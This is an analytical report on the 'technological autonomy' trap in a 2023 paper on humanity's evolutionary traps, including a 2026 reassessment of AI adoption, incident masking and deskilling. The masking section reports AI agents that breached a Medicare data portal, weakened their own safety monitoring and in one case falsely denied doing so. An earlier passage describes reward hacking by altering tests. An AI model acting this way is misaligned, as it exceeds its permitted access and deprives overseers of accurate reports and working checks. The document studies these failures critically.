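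The group places the trap between phases 2 and 3, scaling and masking. Only one other trap, the loss of local social capital, is rated this low. The paper explains that people were already paying attention to the risks of AI and robotics and trying to prevent some of them, but signs of many approaching failures might still be hidden. This fits a little awkwardly with the four-phase model, in which harm stays hidden because people do not notice its early signs. The two statements are compatible if people worry about AI in general but miss particular failures. For instance, a bank might know that lending software can be unfair but not know which applicants its own software has wrongly refused.

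A supplement to the paper sets out criteria for each phase of each trap. Globaia's guide describes the phases of technological autonomy in its own words:

- **Initiation:** early industrial robots and software cut costs and raise productivity.
- **Scaling:** autonomous systems spread through connected activities such as markets, logistics, search and transport. Globaia reports that investment in AI rose from about $5 billion to $176 billion in a decade.
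- **Masking:** people document failures such as biased decisions and false statements by chatbots, but this rarely changes how organisations use the systems.
- **Trapping:** people can no longer switch off systems that run on AI, and misalignment or misuse could be catastrophic and impossible to correct.

Globaia marks masking as the current phase, whereas the paper leaves open whether the trap has moved past scaling. Globaia also stretches the meaning of masking. If people have documented a failure and carry on anyway, the harm is visible and something other than masking is keeping the practice going. That sounds more like the start of trapping.

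The last phase depends on permanence, the difficulty of uninventing a technology. According to the paper, the rapid growth of digital storage is likely to increase this difficulty. AI is especially hard to uninvent because a trained model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Building a nuclear weapon, by contrast, requires scarce materials as well as a design.

People may still be able to switch off a system even if nobody can erase the files behind it. Suppose a city replaces its taxi drivers with self-driving cars and later finds that the cars serve its poorer districts badly. The city can ban the cars even though the knowledge of how to build them will survive. It might be unable to go back, however, because the drivers have found other work and no firm is left to hire new ones. Globaia mentions this kind of obstacle when it writes that an automated sector no longer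 has the human expertise it replaced. In the group's own terms, that is a constraint, a mechanism the paper lists for infrastructure lock-in but not for technological autonomy.

Conflict might also keep people in such a trap. A company that gives up automation while its rivals keep it may lose business, and a state may fear falling behind other states. The group lists conflict as a mechanism for dis- and misinformation but not for technological autonomy. Adding constraints and conflict to the mechanisms for technological autonomy would clarify how people could become unable to leave the trap. It would also give researchers something to look for, such as how many trained workers remain in an automated trade.

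The group writes that many impacts of AI are "largely unknown", although researchers had investigated how AI amplifies social biases. Most of the harm in this trap was therefore hypothetical in 2023, which the group's second criterion allows. The group nevertheless ranks technological autonomy among the four traps that worsen the largest number of others, so a good deal of its importance in the framework is based on expectations.

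### Other traps that involve AI

The framework sorts traps by the kind of harm rather than the technology that causes it, so AI can play a part in several of them. The table below gives the group's ratings for four traps. The roles of AI are based on Globaia's guide because the paper discusses AI almost entirely under technological autonomy.

| Trap | What goes wrong | Possible role of AI | Mechanism | Phase | Trend |
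|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential technology | Arms races produce weapons that could destroy civilisation | Autonomous weapons; advanced AI as a danger in itself | Permanence | 4 | Mixed |
| Technological autonomy | People rely on automated systems that stop serving their needs | Makes or shapes decisions that the people affected cannot inspect | Permanence | 2–3 | Growing |
| Dis- and misinformation | Falsehoods spread and can destabilise democracies | Produces false content at very low cost | Permanence, conflict | 3–4 | Growing |
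| Local social capital loss | Online contact displaces ties between neighbours | Selects posts that keep people on their screens | Scale mismatch | 2–3 | Growing |

A single system can belong to three of these traps at once. A program that chooses posts for a social media feed may promote a false rumour, which is misinformation. It may also keep people at home when they would otherwise have met their neighbours, which reduces local social capital. And if people depend on it for news without being able to see how it chooses posts, their reliance fits the technological autonomy trap. Banning false posts would help with the rumour but do little about the other two problems.

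Autonomous weapons are harder to place. The group uses nuclear weapons as its indicator for existential technology, and its description of that trap centres on arms races. An autonomous weapon that works as its owner intends can still make war more dangerous, so it fits under existential technology. If it selects targets that its owner never wanted, it also fits under technological autonomy. Globaia treats autonomous weapons as a link between the two traps.

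The rating for technological autonomy is therefore not a rating of AI as a whole. Working out how much danger the framework attaches to AI would require estimating what AI contributes to each of the four traps, and the group has not made such an estimate.

### Two meanings of "misaligned"

The paper does not define "misaligned", although the word was already common in discussions of AI when the paper came out. The table refers to systems misaligned to human needs, while the text refers to autonomous technology whose actions do not align with human goals. Needs and goals can differ. A video service that keeps someone watching at two in the morning may serve that person's goal of watching more videos while neglecting their need for sleep.

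AI researchers usually use "misaligned" more narrowly, to describe a model that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because training rewards a measurable substitute for what people want. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests may learn to alter the tests. These researchers ask what the model has learned to aim at, and they may study this in a laboratory before anyone relies on the model.

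A model can be well aligned in this narrower sense and still be part of a system that fails people. If an employer wants software that rejects every applicant with a gap in employment, a model that does this is doing what its operator intended, but capable people who took time off to care for a relative still lose their chance of a job. The trap requires reliance as well as a mismatch, so a model with unintended aims may do little damage if people check its work and can easily do without it.

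*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), which the group cites on bias, illustrates the difference. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted the cost of each patient's treatment and used this as a measure of how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how much help Black patients needed. It did what its designers built it to do, with no hidden aim, but did not meet the needs it was supposed to serve.

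Publicity about the framework has blurred this distinction. *Evolutionary traps for humanity* (2024) lists "misaligned artificial intelligence" among the traps. It comes from GEDB, a research programme at the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences to which several of the group belong. Readers who know the term from AI safety will probably think of a model with dangerous aims of its own. The table's description is broader, since it covers every kind of automation and measures failure by human needs. It is closer to the concern about gradual disempowerment, in which institutions can become misaligned with people even if each AI model does what its operator asks.

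The word "autonomy" also causes confusion. According to Bächle's *The age of machine autonomy* (2023), engineers and computer scientists have given it a fairly narrow technical meaning, which conflicts with philosophical uses centred mainly on human beings. An engineer may call a vacuum cleaner autonomous because it finds its own way around a room, while a philosopher may reserve the word for someone who can reflect on their reasons and choose how to live. The trap requires autonomy only in the engineer's sense, and nothing in the 2023 paper implies that machines have a will.

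### A general theory with missing steps

Philosophers and political theorists used "autonomous technology" in another sense long before the present systems existed. In *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, the French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote about "technique", by which he meant efficient methods in every field, including administration and propaganda as well as machinery. He argued that technique grows by its own logic. Each advance makes others possible, people respond to the problems it causes with more technique, and efficiency crowds out other reasons for choosing. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the long history of the idea that technology is out of control. He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. The 2023 paper cites neither book, but its innovation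 loop closely resembles Ellul's account. The technological autonomy trap resembles it less, because Ellul was concerned with technology as a whole and not with machines that act by themselves. Winner's idea raises a difficulty for the trap, because if people revise what they want to suit an automated system, the mismatch with their goals may disappear although they are no better off.

The main strength of the group's treatment is its comparison of AI with older technologies that people also adopted for good reasons. The comparison draws attention to dependence, which a test of a model's abilities cannot measure. It also suggests asking whether a proposed safeguard adds another system that people will have to rely on and watch over, as software that monitors other software does. Such a safeguard is still worth having if it creates a smaller problem than it solves.

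However, the theory explains why societies keep producing new technology much better than it explains how they might lose control of a particular technology. A step-by-step account would have to show how people move from using a system to depending on it, what makes the system serve them less well, and why they fail to correct or replace it. The paper names the first two steps, dependence and mismatch, but does not explain how one leads to the other or whether they share a cause. Its only explanation for people's failure to correct the system is permanence.

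These steps do not automatically follow from one another. People depend heavily on electric lighting, and it continues to serve them well. Many have bought software that served them badly and gone back to what they used before. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues call their assessment a first step and invite others to develop it. For technological autonomy, most of that work remained to be done in 2023, because the paper had identified a plausible danger without describing how a society would reach it.

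## How the traps were identified and scored

The scores for technological autonomy came from the same process as those for the other 13 traps. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues first surveyed staff at one research centre. A focus group of the paper's authors then proposed the traps, and three authors did the final scoring. The results depend heavily on who took part, though researchers often start exploring a broad subject this way, and the group describes its steps clearly.

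### From 61 processes to 14 traps

The group first asked employees of the Stockholm Resilience Centre an open-ended question about which processes influence the course of the Anthropocene and why they matter. Twenty-eight people replied and named 61 processes. Their answers ranged so widely that the group decided to cover technology, society and the economy as well as ecosystems.

Some participants knew much more about evolution than others, so the group held four seminars with 12 speakers, some of whom co-wrote the paper. The guests included the biologist David Sloan Wilson, the Earth system scientist Timothy Lenton and the economist Jeroen van den Bergh. Topics included multi-level selection and evolutionary economics.

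Ten authors who had taken part in these activities then proposed traps in writing. Eight members of the focus group met for half a day to merge the proposals, bring them to a similar level of detail and look for gaps. Fourteen people attended a second half-day workshop, including some who had proposed no traps and came to scrutinise their colleagues' proposals. The participants agreed on the three criteria for a trap, the final list of 14 traps, and a general model of how traps develop.

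Participants agreed on the criteria and the list together, so they could have fitted the criteria to traps they already had in mind. The four-phase model has a similar weakness, because the group used it to score the same 14 traps that it was based on. The paper's main text does not report which proposals failed, so readers cannot tell how much the criteria excluded.

The seminars may also have influenced the list. People who have just heard a talk on multi-level selection are more likely to think of problems that fit it, and five of the 14 traps correspond to the five steps of the group's multi-level selection loop. The match may reflect how the world works or how the participants prepared. *Polycrisis in the Anthropocene* (Lawrence, 2024) invited wider debate on the subject, and other researchers start from different ideas. A framework that Lawrence developed with colleagues, for example,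 emphasises the connections between global systems. A panel of economists or military historians might also have produced a different list.

### Phases and trends

Peter Søgaard Jørgensen, Raf Jansen and Daniel Avila Ortega assessed the 14 traps. They analysed data, reviewed published research and checked one another's judgements, with input from their co-authors. Many of the traps are too broad to measure directly, so the three chose a narrower indicator for each, guided by their expertise and the available evidence.

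| Trap | Indicator | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Simplification | Ecosystems managed for production | 4 | Growing |
| 2. Growth-for-growth | Gap between economic growth and well-being | 4 | Growing |
| 3. Overshoot | Climate change | 4 | Growing |
| 4. Division | International conflicts | 3–4 | Mixed |
| 5. Contagion | Pandemic events | 4 | Growing |
| 6. Infrastructure lock-in | Fossil fuel infrastructure | 3–4 | Mixed |
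| 7. Chemical pollution | Shortfall in assessing chemicals | 4 | Mixed |
| 8. Existential technology | Nuclear weapons | 4 | Mixed |
| 9. Technological autonomy | AI and robotics | 2–3 | Growing |
| 10. Dis- and misinformation | Post-truth politics | 3–4 | Growing |
| 11. Short-termism | Focus on short-term growth | 4 | Growing |
| 12. Overconsumption | Material and ecological footprints | 4 | Growing |
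| 13. Biosphere disconnect | Lack of knowledge about nature | 3–4 | Growing |
| 14. Local social capital loss | Polarisation linked to social media | 2–3 | Growing |

The paper's main result is that 12 of the 14 traps could be in the trapping phase. Eight of these have an unqualified score of 4, which denotes that phase, and the other four may have reached only the masking phase. Ten traps are growing, including all four structural ones, and four have mixed trends.

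The group also gives an average phase of 3.67. Taking the midpoint of each range gives 3.64, which is close, but an average of phases means little. It assumes that the step from initiation to scaling is equal to the step from masking to trapping, and nothing in the model supports that. The median of 4 is safer because it uses only the order of the phases.

Even the individual phases are less certain than the table suggests. Globaia, which drew its entries from the paper's supplement, lists infrastructure lock-in as 3, compared with 3–4 in the main table, and overconsumption as 3–4, compared with 4. By Globaia's figures, 11 traps rather than 12 could be in the trapping phase. Globaia nevertheless writes that 12 are "already in advanced phases", whereas the paper's wording is only "could be".

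A narrow indicator can also misrepresent a broad trap. The group acknowledges that the apparent rise in new infectious diseases may partly reflect changes in monitoring. It bases its assessment of the loss of local social capital on signs that political polarisation correlates with social media use in many countries. That correlation does not show that social media caused the polarisation, and it is even weaker evidence that people see their neighbours less often.

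A trap can be in a high phase without doing great harm now. Existential technology scores 4, although the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons have so far been mainly local. The group discusses severity separately but does not score it. It proposes tracing how harm spreads from one area of well-being to another. When food production fails, for instance, people may first worry about getting enough to eat, then become undernourished, and eventually more of their children may die. Ranking the traps by danger would require such evidence for each one, but the group found that many direct effects of the structural traps are poorly quantified.

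### The interaction matrix

The same three authors also judged how each trap affects each of the others. They drew on what they learned in the workshops and asked experts among their co-authors to help settle disputes. Direction matters because war may help a disease spread without the disease making war more likely. Each of the 14 traps can affect 13 others, which gives 14 × 13 = 182 ordered pairs.

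The scale had five points: dampening, likely dampening, neutral or uncertain, likely amplifying, and amplifying. The authors judged that 87 pairs, or 48%, had a net dampening or amplifying effect. Almost all were amplifying, meaning that one trap makes another worse.

The exact split between amplifying and dampening links is unclear because the paper contains an arithmetic error. The text gives 83 amplifying and 6 dampening links, which add up to 89 instead of 87. It also gives their shares as 95% and 5%, although 6 out of 87 is 7%. The abstract gives the shares as 45% and 3% of all 182 pairs. The table compares the possible corrections.

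| Amplifying | Dampening | Total | Shares of non-neutral links | Shares of all 182 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 4 | 87 | 95% and 5% | 46% and 2% |
| 82 | 5 | 87 | 94% and 6% | 45% and 3% |
| 81 | 6 | 87 | 93% and 7% | 45% and 3% |

The first correction fits the percentages in the text but not those in the abstract. The other two fit the abstract, but only 81 and 6 also keeps the text's figure for dampening links. Globaia's interactive graphic about the traps, *Navigating the Anthropocene Strait*, gives the same count. Globaia's chart of the matrix draws on the paper's figure and supplementary tables, so 81 and 6 is very probably right. The error doesn't change the general picture, but Globaia's *Anthropocene Traps* (2026), another animated version, repeats the 95% and 5%.

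The group judged that technological autonomy, division, short-termism and overconsumption each amplify eight other traps. If there are 81 amplifying links in total, these four traps account for 32, or 40%, and the other ten average about five each. The group concludes that dealing with a few such traps could relieve several others. Globaia calls them hubs and names five of the eight traps that technological autonomy amplifies. Existential technology, dis- and misinformation, and local social capital loss are the three already linked to AI. The other two are division, which worsens when feeds designed to hold people's attention destabilise politics, and short-termism, which worsens when recommendation algorithms reward immediate clicks. For existential technology, Globaia mentions wider access to dangerous biotechnology as well as autonomous weapons.

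The links to division, short-termism and local social capital loss all concern the software that selects what people see online. They may be three effects of one technology, in which case regulating feeds would weaken all three links but would not reduce the danger from weapons. Some links elsewhere in the matrix are partly true by definition. One example is the link in which short-termism worsens the pursuit of growth, because the indicator for short-termism is itself a focus on short-term economic growth.

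The scale also records how sure the authors were of an effect, not how large they thought it was. If one trap made eight others 1% worse and a second made a single trap 50% worse, only the first would count as a hub, although the second might do far more damage. The middle category, "neutral or uncertain", contains 95 of the 182 pairs and combines those with no effect and those nobody understands.

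A count of eight could easily change with different judges. If a second panel agreed with the first 90% of the time on whether a link amplifies, and its disagreements were random, a trap with eight amplifying links out of 13 would keep exactly eight only about 39% of the time, including cases where lost and new links cancel out. Agreement of 90% would be very good for questions as broad as whether automation worsens short-termism. The finding that technological autonomy has many links is therefore more reliable than its place in the top four.

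Dampening links may also be less rare than the matrix shows. The authors had spent two years discussing self-reinforcing loops, and they were judging a list of things they already considered harmful. Dampening effects are easy to imagine. Lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic cut travel and some kinds of consumption, and many scholars of war think that fear of nuclear weapons has discouraged wars between great powers. AI can help to design vaccines as well as pathogens. Since the matrix records only net effects, each entry has to combine reinforcing and dampening effects, and the authors do not explain in the main text how they weighed them.

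### Two of AI's links examined

Evidence from outside the group can show whether particular links are plausible. The link between AI and misinformation, for example, requires that AI can influence people's beliefs, that people encounter its output in ordinary life, and that they end up with more false beliefs than they would have had without it.

There is good evidence for the first. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes two survey experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. Seven AI models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, both on most of the political issues tested and for positions associated with both parties. An earlier experiment in a similar setting had found no significant difference between persuasion by AI and by humans.

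Persuasion differs from misinformation because accurate arguments can also persuade, but the researchers describe a danger that fits the trap unusually well. As people come to rely on AI for political information and advice, someone who gained control of the systems could use that reliance to persuade them on a mass scale. The harm would come from people's reliance on AI as well as from the quality of its arguments.

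Results from daily life are less alarming. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that eight weeks of covert persuasion by AI barely changed participants' political views. This was a field experiment, which studies people in their normal surroundings instead of in a survey. People taking a survey have agreed to pay attention for at least a few minutes, but in daily life an AI message competes with friends, habits and everything else they read. A small average effect could still matter in a close election, and the finding concerns political opinions rather than belief in particular falsehoods.

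Nobody has yet measured the overall effect well. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) notes that this was the first major American election in which voters could widely use such models. The researchers repeatedly asked the models a fixed set of questions, which helps to show how the answers change but not what voters come to believe. They described the models' influence on public opinion and the spread of information as "still largely unexplored". "Likely amplifying" seems a fair score for this link, because the persuasion experiments support the mechanism but the evidence on its effects does not justify more confidence.

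The link to existential technology depends partly on biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, drawn up with dozens of expert virologists. Many cover know-how that researchers usually learn at the bench. Virologists with internet access correctly answered an average of 22.1% of questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts within their own fields. AI companies have since released considerably more capable models.

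This suggests that AI can make scarce expertise available to more people, including some who would misuse it. The same advice could help someone develop a treatment. Making a dangerous virus also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written test doesn't measure. So the study supports one step in the link between AI and catastrophe, access to knowledge, but doesn't show that the risk has risen or by how much.

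The group's indicator, nuclear weapons, would not show such a change, nor would it show a link through autonomous weapons. To test the link, researchers would first have to choose an indicator that AI could plausibly affect.

Both links also involve deliberate misuse. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request, or gives a terrorist correct laboratory advice, fits the technological autonomy trap only if "human needs" means the needs of everyone affected. The matrix does not separate misuse from cases where a system fails the people who rely on it, although the remedies differ. Screening dangerous requests may help against misuse, while keeping trained people and working alternatives available may help when a system fails.

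### What a replication would need

The scores of Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues work well as a first step. They record what one group of informed researchers found plausible in the early 2020s, and others can dispute each entry. They are a good guide to questions worth studying, but a government cannot use them to decide whether money would do more good against technological autonomy or against overconsumption, because they do not include how strong the links are or how much it would cost to weaken them.

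An independent replication would need experts from several countries who had no part in the original project, covering security, economics, public health and AI as well as sustainability. Each should score only the pairs they know something about. They should work alone at first, without seeing the published matrix, and write down a reason for each score. They can discuss their scores afterwards, once there is a record of how far they disagreed.

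If two panels each called 48% of the pairs non-neutral at random, they would still agree on about half of them (0.48² + 0.52² ≈ 0.50). Agreement on 75% of pairs would then be only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The original paper reports that its three assessors cross-checked their opinions, but not how often they agreed beforehand.

Experts should also rate the size of an effect separately from their confidence in it, on a scale that distinguishes "no effect" from "don't know". When rating AI, they should specify which technology they mean, because a warehouse robot and a chatbot would affect misinformation very differently.

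Researchers could test the three criteria by mixing the 14 traps with decoys, meaning widespread practices that most people regard as beneficial, and asking a new panel to apply the criteria to all of them. Vaccination and teaching children to read could serve as decoys because both began as useful practices and some people have predicted harm from each. If the panel classified many of the decoys as traps, the criteria would be too loose. Another panel could start without a list, to see whether it identified a similar set of 14 traps.

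Improved scores would still rest on judgement, but some links can be checked against events. In *Dynamics of the polycrisis*, Delannoy, Verzier and colleagues traced sudden shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. Two of them also worked on the traps paper. Shocks increasingly occurred together until 2000, after which the pattern changed in ways that varied by region. Because shocks are not traps, these findings neither confirm nor refute the matrix, but they suggest that a single global score for each pair of traps may hide large differences between places.

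Researchers could use such differences to test AI's links. Countries, schools and companies are adopting AI at different speeds, so researchers could record in advance what they expect to get worse where adoption is faster. For misinformation, they might measure how many people believe specific false claims before and after a popular chatbot becomes available, and compare the change with that in similar places where it is not yet available. Places that adopt early also differ in other ways, so the evidence would be stronger if researchers could randomise when each place gets access. They would learn more about AI's position in the network from a few dozen studies of this kind than from another round of scoring.

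## How far AI has moved along the four phases by 2026

In 2023 Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues placed technological autonomy between scaling and masking. This report's reassessment below applies their phases to the evidence up to December 2026. The group might weigh the same evidence differently.

### Scaling

Investment in AI has kept rising. The 2025 edition of Stanford's *AI Index* put worldwide corporate investment in AI at $252 billion for 2024. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI was planning to raise $30 billion, about an eighth of the 2024 worldwide total, in a round that could value the company at around $1.4 trillion. At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta told investors to expect roughly $500 billion of combined capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. Data centres, like pipelines, are sunk costs,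 so a company that has paid for one has a reason to keep using it.

Robots have spread more slowly. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, reports a stock of 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, but the stock grew by only about 410,000, which implies that some 190,000 older machines dropped out of the count. A good part of each year's sales therefore maintains existing automation. According to Popa's *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* (2026), China installed 59% of the new robots, while installations in the European Union fell by 11%. Professional service robots, which work outside manufacturing, are fewer but growing faster. IFR (2026) counted almost 250,000 shipments in 2025, up 24%, with transport and logistics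 the largest use.

Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so these figures measure automation more than AI. The number of users is a better guide to AI itself. OpenAI's weekly users rose by a third in seven months, from 900 million in late February 2026 (CTV News) to 1.2 billion by the end of September (OpenAI, *DevDay 2026 Recap*, 2026).

Far fewer people use agents, which are AI programs that use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. OpenAI's ChatGPT Work and its coding agent, Codex, together had over 35 million weekly users in September, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of the company's total. Earlier in the year OpenAI had reported just over 2 million for Codex alone, but the two figures do not give a growth rate because the later one includes ChatGPT Work. Agents are more important to this trap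 than their small user base would imply, because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone looks, whereas a person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it.

Surveys of American workers give the most detail on how far people rely on AI. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises its workplace surveys, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives earlier results from the same series. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports what employees know about their employer's tools. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a separate tracker of people aged 18 to 64.

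| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI at work at least occasionally | 21% (2023) | 53% (August 2026) | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Gallup |
| Employees who use it daily | 12% (autumn 2025) | 16% (August 2026) | The Philadelphia Inquirer; Gallup |
| Employees who say their organisation has integrated AI tools | 41% (first quarter 2026) | 47% (second quarter 2026) | Kemp |
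| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 40.7% (November 2025) | 45.2% (May 2026) | Nordqvist |

AI use is less common among businesses than among workers. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of those in computing and publishing. The gap exists partly because most businesses are small while a large share of employees work for big ones, and partly because some people use a chatbot at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

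These numbers measure how many people use AI, but not how much they depend on it. The tracker comes closer to measuring dependence. It estimates that people spent 6.3% of all working hours using generative AI in May 2026. If users and non-users work similar hours, a typical user spends about 14% of their working time with it, or five and a half hours in a 40-hour week. The tracker also estimates that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours. Without these tools, American workers would therefore need roughly 2% more time to do the same work, which an economy could absorb. But that assumes they could still do the work unaided, which none of these surveys tests.

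### Masking

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

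The breach was an early sign of failure that stayed hidden for months, even though it happened quickly and no long supply chain separated cause from effect. It was hard to see because a company that runs an agent can look up what the agent did, while the affected organisation may see only some unusual traffic. Alongside shifting baselines and masked interactions, it would make sense to add a third hiding process for AI, in which the party that suffers the harm does not hold the evidence.

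A breach that did serious damage would probably have come to light sooner, because patients or doctors would have complained. That is only partly reassuring, since the aim is to notice early signs while they are still small.

Companies have begun to publish much more about such failures. On 28 September, OpenAI published a statement, *How we will do better for Australia*. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reported two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied having done so. People outside the company can now read about these failures, which is the opposite of masking. However, the published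 cases don't show how many others the company found or how many it missed. The two monitoring cases make the number missed harder to estimate, because if an agent can weaken the system that monitors it, an uneventful log is poorer evidence that nothing happened.

Since January 2026, California has also required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. But the law's definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk, so a data breach with minor effects could easily fall outside it. The reports go to the state rather than to those affected.

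Reported AI incidents have also increased. The *AI Index* for 2025 counted 233 in 2024, 56% more than the year before, using the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-supported archive of reported harms. AI use and press interest in AI failures both grew quickly over the same period, so the count could have risen even if each use had become safer. Incidents could also have risen much more steeply than the count, with most of the increase unreported.

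The best evidence on whether people would notice a serious failure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment (in the narrower sense usual in AI research) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker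 than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review found no hidden disaster, but what it found about the methods for assessing risk is worrying, because reassurance that depends on limited capabilities will not hold as the models improve. However, Anthropic let METR see material it had withheld from the public, and METR published an unflattering verdict, which is a kind of outside check that a seabird caught in an evolutionary trap does not have.

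Much less attention goes to small failures in ordinary work. Kemp reports that one in five American employees do not know whether their organisation has integrated AI tools. These employees are unlikely to report an AI tool's mistakes. Even people who know they are using AI can misjudge what it does for them. In a 2025 METR experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection. They believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the error of nearly 40 percentage points in the programmers' judgement of their own work is harder to dismiss.

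### Knowledge of how to build AI

The trapping mechanism of permanence covers at least three claims about AI: that people cannot unlearn how to build it, that nobody can recall a model once its files are public, and that organisations lose the skills and staff they would need to go back to working without it. The claims differ in how well the evidence supports them and in who would be trapped.

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues state that nuclear weapons have proved hard to uninvent, citing *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The paper gives more reason for optimism than their summary does, because it supports the idea that people could uninvent nuclear weapons in a qualified sense. Drawing partly on interviews with weapons designers, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that written plans are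 not enough to build a bomb, since designers also rely on judgement that they pick up from experienced colleagues and by practice. If all design work stopped and a generation of designers retired without successors, much of that judgement would disappear, and a later government would have to reinvent part of the technology rather than copy it.

In principle the same holds for AI. Training a leading model takes practical judgement that few people have and enormous numbers of specialised chips. But the basic methods are in textbooks and published papers, many people practise them, and a student can train a small model on one computer. That knowledge would fade only after a worldwide halt lasting decades, so the claim is right for practical purposes. Knowing how to build a technology does not by itself trap anyone, though, because people can have that knowledge without depending on the technology,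 as with airships.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in a file. When Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop people from sharing them. Deleting a model that is already public doesn't stop its spread either. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from the main site for sharing models, and other users soon uploaded their own copies.

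Released weights are almost permanent. This matters most for misuse, because a developer who finds out that a released model helps with something dangerous can't withdraw it. This permanence has less effect in practice because large models need expensive hardware to run, and most old models fall out of use once better ones appear, although their files survive.

The claim does not apply to models that companies keep on their own computers, which include most of the strongest ones. A company can withdraw such a model whenever it likes, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. After many users complained, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days, but retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Users' attachment to the model, rather than any technical obstacle, delayed its withdrawal. They eventually moved to other models, mostly from OpenAI, so the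 case shows that people can give up a particular model but not that they can give up AI.

### Skills and staff

The part of permanence most relevant to reliance is whether people can still do without AI. Globaia claims that lost expertise does not return but cites no study of AI to support this, though a few exist.

The best-known study is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large intestine with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, examinations were done with or without the AI, depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared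 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | With at least one adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors were experts who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A likely explanation is that they had got used to waiting for the marker and searched less carefully when it wasn't there.

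The study cannot rule out other explanations, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so busier doctors may have had less time to look. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI raises detection, yet the last row of the table shows that even with its help the doctors found adenomas less often than they had unaided a few months earlier. The difference is small enough that it could be chance, but it may also mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. If so, part of the 6-point fall has nothing to do with lost skill. The study ended after three months, so nobody knows whether the doctors would have recovered their old rate if the centres had switched the AI off.

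In a newer experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library and randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, and had not finished the task significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better on the quiz than people who had it write the code. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study, but the experiment covered only one short session, and some of the AI users might have caught up after a month on the job.

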